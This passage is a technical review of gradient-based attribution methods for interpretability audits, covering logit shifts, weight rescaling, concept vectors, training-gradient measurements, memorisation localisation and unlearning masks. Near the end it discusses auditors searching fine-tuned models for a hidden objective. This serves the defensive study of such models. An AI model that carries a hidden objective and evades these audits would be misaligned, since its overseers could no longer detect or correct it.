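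A concept score can saturate just as a probability does, because probes often turn a raw score into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function. In the two-unit network, the raw score of 4 becomes a probability of 0.982, where the function's slope is only about 0.018. The gradient estimate of the drop in probability from removing unit one is 4.5 × 0.018, or 0.08, but the actual drop is 0.60. Differentiating the probe's raw score avoids this error.

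### Adding the same function to every logit

A single logit keeps its slope at high confidence, but part of that slope may have no bearing on the model's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret show this for gradients with respect to inputs. Write fᵢ for the logit of answer i, and add the same function g to every logit. The softmax then gives

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

since exp(g) cancels. All probabilities stay the same, and so do the loss and its gradient. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any function at all.

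Nothing in this argument is special to inputs. If one head adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" alone and another adds 4 to the logit of every token, a ranking by the logit of "Mary" puts the second head first, 4 to 1. Removing the second head changes no prediction. A logit difference cancels the shift, because

(f_a + g) − (f_b + g) = f_a − f_b

and it scores the heads 1 and 0. Another way to see this is that the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, their log-odds, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes. It can't change unless the predictions do. Subtracting the average logit from each logit also removes g. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this kind of centring to anyone who uses single logits, and say that such logits tend to work in practice.

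Logit gradients usually look sensible, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits implicitly model how likely an image is for a given class, and that ordinary training happens to make this implicit model resemble real images. To test this, they trained image classifiers with penalties that improved or worsened the resemblance, then deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the network with the worsened resemblance did worst, although that network's accuracy was 74.9%, not far below the standard network's 78.0%. The network with the improved resemblance was only 72.2% accurate, but its gradients identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did.

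That last result is hard to explain if a logit's gradient reflects only what the predictions depend on. The paper recommends avoiding logit gradients where possible. This gives auditors of language models a reason to use gradients of differences between logits instead, though the experiments concern pixels and don't show how large the shift is across the heads of a trained transformer. More generally, gradient explanations can change while a model's predictions stay the same.

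### Rescaling the weights

Some scores depend on how a network's weights are scaled. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so one can multiply all the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next by α without changing what the network computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that this shrinks the gradient by a factor of α in the first layer and increases it by a factor of α in the second. With α = 10, the ratio of the two gradient norms changes 100-fold.

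A network with one unit in each layer shows the arithmetic. Let o = v · ReLU(wx), with x = 1.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| w, v | 2, 3 | 20, 0.3 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Slope with respect to w | 3 | 0.3 |
| Slope with respect to v | 2 | 20 |
| Slope × weight, for w and for v | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

Ranking by gradient norm puts w first in the original network and v first in the rescaled one. Gradient times weight is the same in both networks because the factors of 10 cancel.

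The same freedom exists for each hidden unit separately. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α. Rescaling units by different amounts can reorder a ranking by gradient norm, even within a layer. The rescaling also multiplies the unit's activation by α and divides the gradient with respect to that activation by α, so gradient times activation stays the same but the norm of the activation gradient changes.

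Many language models use activation functions other than ReLU, but their attention heads can be rescaled in a similar way. A head multiplies what it reads by a value matrix, takes a weighted average over positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Both multiplications are linear, so one can multiply the value matrix (and its bias, if it has one) by 10 and divide the output matrix by 10 without changing the head's output.

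In practice, training is unlikely to produce very uneven scales. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) observes that rescaling a trained network creates gradients large enough to destabilize further training, so the network ends up computing a different function. But moderate differences in scale are enough to change the ranking of components with close scores, and anyone who edits a model after training can choose the scales freely.

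### Equal totals in every layer

Rescaling also constrains sums of gradient times weight. Let R be any target quantity computed from the network's output. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves R unchanged, so the derivative of R with respect to α is zero. At α = 1, this derivative equals the sum of gradient times weight over the incoming weights and bias, minus the same sum over the outgoing weights. The two sums are therefore equal for every hidden unit.

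Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) call this a conservation law in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, because the score entering a unit equals the score leaving it. The law holds at any stage of training. The outgoing weights of one layer's units are the incoming weights of the next layer's, so in a fully connected ReLU network without biases every layer has the same total score. This total is the output times the slope of R with respect to the output. If R is the output itself, the total equals the output, as in the table above, where both layers score 6. If R is the loss, the total is the error times the output, which is zero at an exact fit.

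The totals therefore can't show which layer matters most, and the averages differ only because the layers differ in size. If each layer's total score is 6, the average per weight is 0.006 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 0.00006 in a layer of 100,000.

Tanaka and colleagues confirmed in an untrained VGG-19, an image classifier, that a layer's average score is inversely related to its size. The law is exact only for signed sums, but scores computed from absolute values also followed the pattern. When a pruning method removed the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network in a single step, it took a disproportionate share from the largest layer. At high enough compression, it removed every weight in that layer, which made the network untrainable.

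A low score for a single weight in a wide layer can be correct, since removing one of 100,000 weights may well have a tiny effect. But it doesn't imply that the layer as a whole matters less. An auditor who shortlists the top 500 weights or neurons in the whole model would tend to miss a concept that a wide layer spreads over many units. Ranking within layers would reduce that risk. Scoring groups of units together would also reduce it, if the groups are parts of a layer rather than whole layers.

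In a network with biases, the total that is equal across layers includes each layer's weights, its biases and the biases of all later layers. If a skip connection carries information around a layer, that layer's total can differ from the others because the input can reach the output without passing through its weights. Normalisation, softmax attention and smooth activation functions also break the law for a transformer as a whole. The law still holds within each attention head, between the value matrix with its bias and the output matrix, because the scaling argument applies to that pair. Summing signed gradient times weight over each therefore always gives the two the same score, so an auditor can't use it to determine which is more important.

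The law also helps explain why training tends to avoid lopsided scales. Under gradient descent with very small steps, half the square of a weight w changes at a rate of −w · ∂L/∂w, the negative of its gradient-times-weight score. Since these scores have the same total in every layer, the squared norms of all layers grow or shrink by the same amount. Tanaka and colleagues found that in VGG-19 trained on small images, the average squared weight of a layer moved toward being inversely proportional to the layer's size. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so it does not directly cover AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.

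### Producing a concept and using it

Components can carry a concept in two ways. Some produce it, by making a later layer's activations indicate it, and others use it, by turning those activations into behaviour. One finds producers by differentiating a concept score with respect to earlier components, but finding users requires differentiating the behaviour.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the standard tool for the second task. The analyst collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, along with random examples, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at some layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector v. The sensitivity of a class to the concept is then

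S = ∇h(a) · v

where h is the logit of the class, say zebra, and a is the vector of activations. S is the slope of the zebra logit as the activations move in the direction of stripes.

In the two-unit network, the activations are the outputs of the units, and the concept score 3u₁ − u₂ has the direction (3, −1). The slopes of the network's output with respect to the activations are (1, 1). The dot product of the two is 2, so moving towards the concept raises the output. A second concept, u₁ − u₂, has the direction (1, −1) and a score of 1. Gradient times weight gives the units 1.5 and −0.5 for this score, so both units affect how strongly the concept is present. But the dot product of its direction with (1, 1) is zero, so the output does not depend on this concept. An auditor who looked only at the units that produce a concept could report a protected attribute that has no effect on any decision.

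S describes a direction and does not identify which later components respond to it, but in a transformer it can be split into contributions from those components. A small step along v in the residual stream reaches the input of every later component. To first order, S is therefore the sum, over these components, of the slope of h at the component's input times v, plus the effect of the direct path to the output. The terms are connection scores as in attribution patching, with the concept direction in place of the change in an earlier component's output. These terms can have opposite signs, so the contributions of two important heads may cancel in S and still appear in the breakdown.

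Kim and colleagues summarise a class by the fraction of its inputs for which S is positive. To guard against meaningless vectors, they retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random examples and test whether the fractions differ reliably from 0.5. The fraction ignores the size of S, so a concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 on every zebra gets the maximum score of 1. *Best of both worlds* (2021) adds that even a large S shows only that the gradient lines up with the concept vector, not how much the concept contributed to the decision, because gradients saturate here too. S is also the slope of a single logit, so it has the same problem with shifts in all the logits, which differentiating a logit difference would remove.

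The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept's strength plus some noise, and another's is the same noise alone. A good classifier subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). But when the concept becomes stronger, only the first activation changes, which gives the direction (1, 0). If the behaviour equals the first activation plus twice the second, its slope is +1 along (1, 0) but −1 along (1, −1), so an auditor who used the classifier's direction would get the sign of the concept's effect wrong.

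*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports errors of this kind in trained image classifiers. In a controlled test on pictures of artificial birds, classifier-based vectors gave one network a negative overall sensitivity to wings, although the correct sign was positive. Vectors that followed the pattern of the activations correctly measured it as positive. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept vectors may also have inconsistent effects across layers, mix related concepts, or depend on where in the image the concept appears.

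A linear direction may also be too simple for the concept. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, allow any differentiable concept score g, which they obtain by fine-tuning a copy of the model to predict the concept. They estimate how much the behaviour f changes per unit change in the concept:

CG = (∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖²

Many different changes to the activations would raise the concept score by one unit, and the formula uses the smallest. In the example with the noisy neuron, the smallest change is (½, −½), so Concept Gradient gives −½, which also has the wrong sign.

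For a linear concept, Concept Gradient differs from Kim and colleagues' sensitivity only in that it divides by ‖∇g‖² instead of ‖∇g‖. This can matter when activations have very different scales. Bai and colleagues construct a network with y = 0.1x₀ + x₁, where the concepts are the two inputs, so the second should count ten times as much as the first. But a hidden layer stores x₀ at a hundredth of its size, and at that layer the sensitivities are 10 for the first concept and 1 for the second. Concept Gradient gives 0.1 and 1. Bai and colleagues found that the choice of normalisation made little difference in practice, probably because well-trained networks rarely have such extreme differences in scale.

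Allowing curved concepts brought a larger gain. Bai and colleagues used real datasets in which people had labelled the relevant concepts, and measured how many of these concepts were among the 30 highest-scoring ones. Concept Gradient did 6% better than the linear method at its best layer and 30% better averaged over layers, so it depends less on choosing the right layer. However, the labels record what people consider relevant to a class, and a model may rely on something else.

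When concepts are correlated, as protected attributes often are, an auditor must also choose whether to score them separately or jointly. Suppose the behaviour is x₀ + x₁ and the two concepts are x₀ and x₀ + 0.1x₁. Scored separately, they get 1 and about 1.09. Scored jointly, so that each counts only for what the other does not explain, they get −9 and 10. The joint scores measure something narrower, the effect of changing one concept while the other stays fixed, and they are large and opposite in sign here because the concepts are so similar. Bai and colleagues found that separate scores agreed better with the human labels.

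## Gradients measured in trained networks

Researchers have measured how close real training runs come to a stationary point. Two different gradients appear in such measurements. The full-data gradient averages over the whole training set, and it is the one that must be zero at a stationary point. The batch gradient averages over the examples in a single training step, and it is the one that developers usually log. For a random batch of B examples, the expected squared norm of the batch gradient is

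E‖g_B‖² = ‖∇L‖² + σ²/B

∇L is the full-data gradient, and σ is the typical distance between it and the gradient of one example. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) plots σ and the norm of ∇L for the image classifier ResNet-101 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In one run, the norm of ∇L is about 0.45 and σ is about 3.6. A batch of 32 images would have a gradient norm of about 0.78, and noise would account for two thirds of its square. Even at an exact stationary point, where ∇L is zero, the batch norm would be 0.64, so a large batch gradient does not show that training stopped before reaching a stationary point.

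### Full-data gradients

Zhang and colleagues first trained with a standard schedule that divides the learning rate (the step size) by 10 every 30 passes through the data. The loss levelled off within each stage, but the full-data gradient norm stayed roughly unchanged over training and σ grew. The norm did not go to zero at constant learning rates either, and it was larger at smaller learning rates. Extending one run from 90 passes to 300 did not reduce the norm. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset, the norm could reach zero.

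Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurement on two image tasks and two language models.

| Network | Training data | Full-data gradient norm during training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Fell | Tran and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Rose | Tran and colleagues |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | Roughly unchanged | Zhang and colleagues |
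| Transformer-XL | WikiText-103 | Stayed above zero | Zhang and colleagues |
| BERT | C4 web text | Fell with AdamW | Tran and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | The Pile | Hardly fell | Tran and colleagues |

The values for the three language models are estimates. For BERT and GPT-2, Tran and colleagues used a batch of 100,000 because computing the gradient over the whole dataset was infeasible. At that size, the noise is only about 0.3% of σ.

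Part of the pattern arises because a network that can fit nearly all its training examples has almost no errors left to produce a gradient. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where the model does not overfit. BERT is harder to explain because its gradient fell even though it never saw all of its data. The table therefore gives no rule for predicting which case a new model falls into.

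A well-trained network may still have sizeable gradients on individual examples. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, report that these gradients did not vanish in their well-optimised image classifiers, so their spread across examples still provided a usable signal for scoring. In small networks, the average outer product of per-example gradients also had much the same structure as the Hessian, apart from its overall scale. This similarity supports using squared per-example gradients as a proxy for curvature, at least in image models of that period.

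### Why the loss can settle when the weights do not

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weights keep oscillating while the loss, averaged over many steps, stays level. The two-weight loss from earlier, 50(w₁ − 1)² + 0.005(w₂ − 1)², shows how this can happen. Its curvature along w₁ is 100, so with a learning rate of 0.02, each step of gradient descent multiplies w₁ − 1 by 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1. If w₁ starts at 1.01, it alternates between 1.01 and 0.99 forever, and the slope of the loss along w₁ alternates between +1 and −1.

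Suppose training stops with w₁ at 1.01. The first-order estimate is that deleting w₁ lowers the loss by 1.01. One step later, the estimate is that deletion raises the loss by 0.99. In both cases, deletion actually raises the loss by about 50. The size of the slope does rank the weights correctly here, because the slope for w₂ is at most 0.01 while w₂ is between 0 and 2. A gradient left over from oscillation can therefore reflect curvature, which makes it more useful than pure noise, but its sign depends on the step at which training stops.

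Tran and colleagues found signs of such overshooting in real networks. After each step, they computed the gradient on a fresh batch and multiplied it by the step just taken. A positive product means the loss is now rising in the direction of that step. The average product was positive in almost all their deep-learning experiments. The exception was GPT-2 on the Pile, where the average became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to C4.

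Oscillation also means that a steady loss is no evidence that the weights are steady. In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) trained four copies of the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate. The test accuracies settled to the same distribution, while the second-layer weights followed very different paths. Developers often lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training, which stops the weights from changing whether or not the gradient has vanished. Chandramoorthy and colleagues caution that a rapidly vanishing learning rate can force convergence to arbitrary points. An auditor with several late checkpoints could compute the ranking on each and see whether it is stable.

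### Batch gradients that grow late in training

In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens. Its batch gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect.

The explanation combines weight decay, normalisation and the learning-rate schedule. If a normalisation layer directly follows a layer with weights x, those weights are scale-invariant, so the gradient g is perpendicular to x. A gradient step with learning rate γ therefore lengthens x: by Pythagoras, it adds γ²‖g‖² to the squared length. Weight decay with strength λ removes about 2λγ‖x‖². The two balance when

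‖g‖ / ‖x‖ = √(2λ/γ)

As the schedule lowers γ, the growth term shrinks faster than the decay term, so the weights get shorter. If the weights are scale-invariant, this increases their gradient. If γ falls to a hundredth of its peak, the ratio at which the two terms balance rises tenfold. The actual ratio lags because small steps change the weights slowly.

Defazio tested this by also reducing the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the balanced ratio constant. The change lowered the loss and removed most of the late increase, so most of the doubling was a by-product of the training recipe. The formula is only approximate for transformers, where normalisation does not directly follow each layer of weights.

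At this balance, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm is √(2λ/γ) for every normalised layer, so ranking these layers by batch gradient norm is the same as ranking them by weight norm. The ranking gives no information about what any of the layers does. In a ResNet-50 trained at a constant learning rate, the measured ratios of all the normalised layers quickly converged to the predicted value of about 0.045. At that ratio, a layer with weight norm 10 has a gradient norm of 0.45 and a layer with weight norm 20 has 0.9. Ye's size-corrected gradient norm would likewise reduce to the typical size of a weight. The ranking is less predictable under AdamW, where the balance involves norms that weight each parameter differently.

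### Memorised paragraphs

Gradients also vary with the text used to compute them. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model whose training data is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of paragraphs from that data and let it continue with the most likely token each time. They classed 442 paragraphs as memorised because the model reproduced all of the next 50 tokens correctly, and 12,422 as non-memorised because it reproduced at most the first 10. They scored each attention and MLP matrix by the largest absolute gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens with respect to any single weight in the matrix.

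The memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as expected from their smaller errors. But more of their gradient was in the lower layers, while for non-memorised paragraphs more was in the higher layers. (According to one figure caption in the paper, memorised text has lower gradients in the lower layers, which conflicts with the abstract, main text and conclusion.) On a single prediction, a smaller error shrinks the gradients of all layers by about the same factor, so it can explain the smaller total but is unlikely to explain the shift between layers.

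The gradients had not vanished, because a model can recite a text correctly without giving each token a high probability. In five examples from the paper, the average loss per token ranges from 0.26 to 1.07, which corresponds to typical probabilities of 0.77 to 0.34 for the correct token.

To isolate the weights involved in memorisation, Stoehr and colleagues defined a contrastive target:

C = −L(memorised) + KL(non-memorised)

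Minimising C raises the loss on a memorised paragraph. The second term, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on non-memorised paragraphs, penalises changes to those predictions. With this target, too, the value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 (counting from 0) had the highest score. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero in the unmodified model. The contrastive gradient there is just the loss gradient on the memorised paragraph with its sign reversed. The KL term affects the gradient only once the weights change.

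Training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps, made the model forget more of the memorised paragraphs than training all the weights did, with less effect on the other paragraphs. Training a random 0.1% did not work at all. This shows that the gradient ranking helps identify which weights to edit. It is weaker evidence about where the model stores the text, since weights with large gradients are by definition those where a small step changes the loss most. Activation patching identified other components. Separate evidence does link head 2 to memorisation. It attends mostly to rare tokens, and changing a single distinctive token in the prompt could disrupt a recitation.

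### Differences between layers

Comparing two kinds of text within one model keeps the architecture the same. Comparing gradient sizes across a model's layers is harder. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) studied 12-layer transformers with 125 million parameters. In the older design, which normalises after adding a component's output to the residual stream, later layers had much larger gradients than early ones. In the newer design, which normalises each component's input, early layers had the larger gradients. Extra normalisation made gradient sizes more similar across layers.

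Sorting components from all layers by gradient norm could therefore put mostly early layers at the top in one design and mostly late layers in the other, regardless of the concept. However, Shleifer and colleagues took these measurements at the beginning of training, on one MLP matrix per layer. The pattern may not persist in a finished model, and the balance that Defazio describes would tend to replace it with one that follows the weight norms. For a finished model, it is safer to divide each component's gradient norm by its layer's gradient norm on ordinary text, or to rank components only within layers.

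### Attention that saturates as weights grow

Saturation inside the network can flatten every target quantity, including a concept score, whereas a small error shrinks only gradients that pass through the loss. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined 104 checkpoints of the T5 language model and found that its weight norm grew with the square root of the number of training steps. They proved that if all weights keep growing at the same rate, the network approaches a saturated version of itself, in which each attention head attends only to the tokens with the highest attention score.

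When a head divides its attention between two tokens and the first gets a share a, the slope of a with respect to the difference between the two attention scores is a(1 − a). That slope is 0.0066 when the difference is 5 and 0.00005 when it is 10. The head's query and key matrices affect the output only through these scores, so their gradients can nearly vanish even though removing the head would matter. The value matrix keeps its gradient, which is proportional to a, and a is close to 1. An auditor who scores a head's matrices separately should therefore not read a low query or key score as a sign that the head is inactive.

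Merrill and colleagues measured saturation by multiplying all of a model's weights by 1,000 and comparing its internal representations before and after. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was at least 0.9 in the final layers of T5 and XLNet but 0.65 in RoBERTa's. It was 1.00 in small transformers that the researchers trained themselves. A high similarity does not establish that the slopes are near zero, because many heads in the small models spread their attention evenly over the whole sentence, and such heads do not lose their gradients in this way. Weights also do not always grow. Defazio saw the weight norm fall rapidly under AdamW in the run with 120 million parameters.

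### Reading the loss gradient of an audited model

The language models in these measurements are small by current standards and were only pretrained. Audits usually concern models that have also gone through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Stoehr and colleagues note that models tuned to follow instructions may memorise in entirely different ways.

Later training also changes which gradient we should expect to be small. Fine-tuning that makes several passes over a few thousand examples is more like the CIFAR-10 runs than like pretraining, so the gradient on those examples may come close to zero. That would be a problem for an auditor, because those examples may be the ones that taught the model a hidden objective. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so at a stationary point the gradient of average reward would be zero, but the gradient of the next-token loss could be any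 size.

A small full-data gradient is no reason to drop a component from the shortlist, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes and removing the component is a large one. A large full-data gradient means a slight adjustment to the component would still improve the model on that data. The component may matter for the behaviour, but the gradient may also be large because the weights are small, the last training step overshot, or the data differ from the training data.

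An auditor using batch gradients must first rule out noise, for example by computing a component's gradient on two independent batches and taking the dot product. The noise in the two batches is unrelated, so the dot product's expected value is the squared norm of the full-data gradient, without the σ²/B term. If the dot product is close to zero while both norms are large, the norms mostly measure how much the component's gradient varies between examples.

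## Weight gradients compared with removing the component

One way to check a ranking by loss gradient is to remove each component and see whether performance drops most for those ranked highest. Ye did this with four-layer transformers whose 20 components (four heads and one MLP per layer) are few enough to remove one by one. Ye trained the models from scratch to reverse or sort a list of whole numbers, with up to ten random seeds per task.

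The training lists had three to seven numbers, but Ye tested the models on lists of eight to eleven to find which components let a model generalise to longer lists. For each seed, Ye chose a length at which the model got 20% to 75% of lists entirely right. The gradient score was the size-corrected norm described earlier, computed on these longer lists. The ablation score was the drop in accuracy after replacing a component's output with its average.

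Spearman's rho between the two rankings averaged 0.72 on reversal, with seeds ranging from 0.59 to 0.82, and 0.27 on sorting, with seeds ranging from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero instead of the average gave 0.73 and 0.34, so the gap between the tasks appears with both types of ablation.

A rho of −0.18 in one seed is too weak to support Ye's description of the gradient there as "actively inversely predictive". Rho between unrelated rankings of 20 components varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. The average rho on the sorting task has a standard error of about 0.08, so the gradient did carry some information there. In a preliminary check on one seed, Ye also compared the gradient with activation patching and got a rho of −0.445. Chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about one time in twenty.

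### Heroes, Bloats and layers

Ye labels the components on which the two rankings disagree. A Hidden Hero ranks at least six places lower by gradient than by ablation, and a Gradient Bloat ranks at least six places higher. Six places is a low threshold, since about half of all components would differ by at least that much if the rankings were unrelated. On sorting, 66 of the 160 heads differed by six places or more.

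The Bloats and Heroes were concentrated in different layers, which chance does not explain. Across the ten sorting seeds, layer 1 (counting from 0) had 21 Bloats and one Hero, while layer 3 had 17 Heroes and no Bloats. The average gradient norms in layers 0 to 3 were 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052, so a ranking that pools all layers will tend to place heads from layer 1 above those from layer 3. This is the problem, described earlier, with comparing gradient sizes across layers. Ye does not report rankings within each layer, which would show whether the gradient carries any information beyond a head's depth.

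Ye also argues that particular heads have stable roles, because head 3 in layer 3 was a Hero in seven of ten seeds and two heads in layer 1 were Bloats in six. But the heads within a layer start out interchangeable, so a head's number doesn't identify the same head across seeds. Layer 1 had 21 Bloats across the ten seeds, so each of its four heads would be a Bloat in about five seeds on average.

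### Removing several components at once

Ye attributes the Bloats to redundancy. Removing a single Bloat from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing all of a model's Bloats lowered it by 43.8 points. If several heads can do the same job, as in Nanda's example of two interchangeable components, a test that removes one at a time will score them all as unimportant.

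The effect of redundancy on a gradient ranking depends on how the heads combine. Suppose two heads with outputs a and b determine the logit difference between the correct answer and its rival.

| The lead | Gradient × activation, a and b | Drop from removing a or b alone | Drop from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, with a = b = 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| The larger of a = 3 and b = 2.9 | 3 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 | 3 |
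| a + b capped at 3, with a = b = 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 |

In the second row, the gradient gives the first head full credit and the backup none. The first head looks like a Bloat under single ablations, but the gradient correctly identifies it as the head that currently produces the behaviour. The third row is worse for an auditor, because neither the gradient nor single ablations detect either head. Only removing the two together reveals them. Kramár and colleagues propose patching random subsets, which could catch such a pair if a subset happens to include both.

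Ye reports that joint removal does 14 times more damage than the individual results predict. That figure divides the 43.8-point drop from removing several components together by the 3.1-point average drop from removing one. Joint removal should instead be compared with the sum of the single drops, because it would do more damage than one average removal even if the effects only added up. Ye counts 35 Bloat heads over ten seeds, or 3.5 per model, so the sum is about 11 points and the ratio is about 4. Any MLPs among the Bloats would lower the ratio further.

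The results also vary widely between seeds. In two seeds, removing the components together reduced accuracy to zero. In another, removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14. Joint removal involves at least two components, so the individual drops add up to at least 18 points, which is more than the joint drop.

Even a ratio of 4 does not show that the Bloats compensate for one another, because Ye's accuracy measure counts a list as correct only if every number is right. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the lead of the correct number and the rest of the model subtracts 3, leaving a lead of 3. Removing one head reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still right, but removing two reduces it to −1 and makes the answer wrong. Accuracy therefore falls to zero only when heads are removed together, even though no head compensates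 for another. Measuring the logit difference would distinguish compensation from this threshold effect. It would also help to remove the same number of non-Bloat components as a control, since a model with only 20 components may fail after losing any three or four of them.

Ye also removed the top two Heroes and the top two Bloats from each model.

| Task | Mean rho | Points lost without two Heroes | Points lost without two Bloats |
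|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 | 36.4 | 10.1 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 13.9 | 25.4 |

On sorting, where the correlation was poor, removing the pair that the gradient ranked higher did more damage than removing the other pair. That order is still uncertain with ten seeds, because the drop for Bloats had a standard deviation of 23.2 points across seeds. On reversal, the gradient ranked the pairs in the wrong order despite the high correlation. An auditor who tested only the top of the reversal ranking could have missed the components that mattered most.

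These results don't test whether training makes the loss gradient vanish, because Ye took the gradients on longer lists than the models had trained on, and the models got at least a quarter of those lists wrong. Training also aimed for only 90% accuracy, so the models would still have made errors on lists of the original length. The low correlation on sorting must have other causes, and the plausible ones are redundancy and differences in gradient size between layers.

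Ye, the study's only author, tested very small models and leaves replication on pretrained models such as GPT-2 to future work. Ye argues that gradients should do best on simple tasks, so the gap should be wider in larger models. This is a guess, and the nearest evidence from pretrained models suggests the opposite.

### Whole layers of pretrained models

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) bypassed each layer of a pretrained model in turn and ranked the layers by how much the loss rose. They then compared this ranking with several scores that took less compute. In transformers, the gradient-based scores agreed with the ranking. In Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B, bypassing layers with a larger average squared gradient tended to raise the loss more.

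Bypassing a layer removes all its heads and its MLP at once, so redundancy within the layer can't mask its importance. This may partly explain why the gradient does better here than in Ye's sorting models. Abbes and colleagues also average the gradient norms of individual examples, so their result could hold even if the gradient over the full dataset were zero.

The agreement is less useful to an auditor than it sounds. In the transformers, the damage from removing components was concentrated in the early layers, with the first layer alone accounting for about 62% of the total. Any score that falls with depth would correlate with this pattern, even if it contained no information about individual heads.

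The study found a different order when it measured where fine-tuning changes a model. In every transformer it tested of up to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning changed weights most in late layers, and removing those layers tended to do the least damage. In the two largest transformers, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the relation between weight change and damage from removal was close to zero. A ranking of what the model needs in general could therefore mislead an auditor looking for an objective added by fine-tuning. The largest weight changes may not carry that objective, but they are a reasonable place to look if the auditor also has the original model.

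### Choosing which weights to edit

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget part of its training data, and some use the loss gradient to choose which weights to change. SalUn computes the gradient of the loss on the data to be forgotten and allows changes only to the weights with the largest absolute gradients. It then trains the model to give random wrong labels to that data and the right labels to everything else.

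*SalUn* (2023) compared several unlearning methods with and without the mask, and reported that random labelling with the mask did best. But any mask limits how much the model can change, which may help even if the mask picks out the wrong weights. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) added the mask to another method and reported an improvement when the data to be kept was unavailable. The paper suggests that the mask probably acted as regularisation, by stopping training from changing weights that had little to do with the forgotten data.

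Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* by replacing SalUn's mask with a random one of the same size. They made the image classifier ResNet-18 forget one class at a time, using ten classes from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three seeds per class. In the main comparison, each mask covered half the weights. The starting model, training objective, learning rate and number of passes were the same throughout.

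Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero with either mask and with no mask. To see whether the network still represented the class internally, the researchers averaged the final-layer activations of five images from the class and checked whether other images of the class lay closest to that average.

| Weights that could change (CIFAR-10) | Images of the forgotten class recovered |
|---|---|
| Half with the largest gradients (SalUn) | 93.2% |
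| Random half | 93.9% |
| All | 93.6% |
| Half with the largest average squared gradients | 93.4% |
| None; model retrained without the class | 41.5% |

The first four results are statistically equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points, which Habbati and colleagues set in advance. On CIFAR-100, this measure was too noisy to show whether the results were equivalent, but a linear probe identified the class equally well, to within 0.6 points, with either mask or no mask. For three CIFAR-10 classes, masks covering between 10% and 70% of the weights gave similar results.

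The gradient ranking added nothing here, but this test could hardly have shown a benefit. The class remained almost fully recoverable even when every weight could change, so the training objective was failing to erase it, and no choice of weights could have fixed that. The shortlist was also very large, at half the weights. When Stoehr and colleagues edited only 0.1% of a language model's weights to remove memorised text, choosing the weights by gradient worked and choosing them at random did not.

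Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to where the gradient is concentrated. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of its squared norm lies in the classifier and the last two of the network's four blocks, so every mask mostly affects the same region. However, the classifier and the last block account for about 83% of the squared norm and hold about 75% of the weights, so most of the concentration reflects the number of weights there.

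The paper also concludes that SalUn would select largely the same weights for any class, but its figures suggest that the overlap is only slightly above chance. Masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes have a Jaccard index (the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one) of 0.397, compared with 0.333 for two random halves of the weights. This means that 57% of the weights selected for one class are also selected for the other, when chance alone would give 50%. Even so, the choice between the masks made no difference to the outcome.

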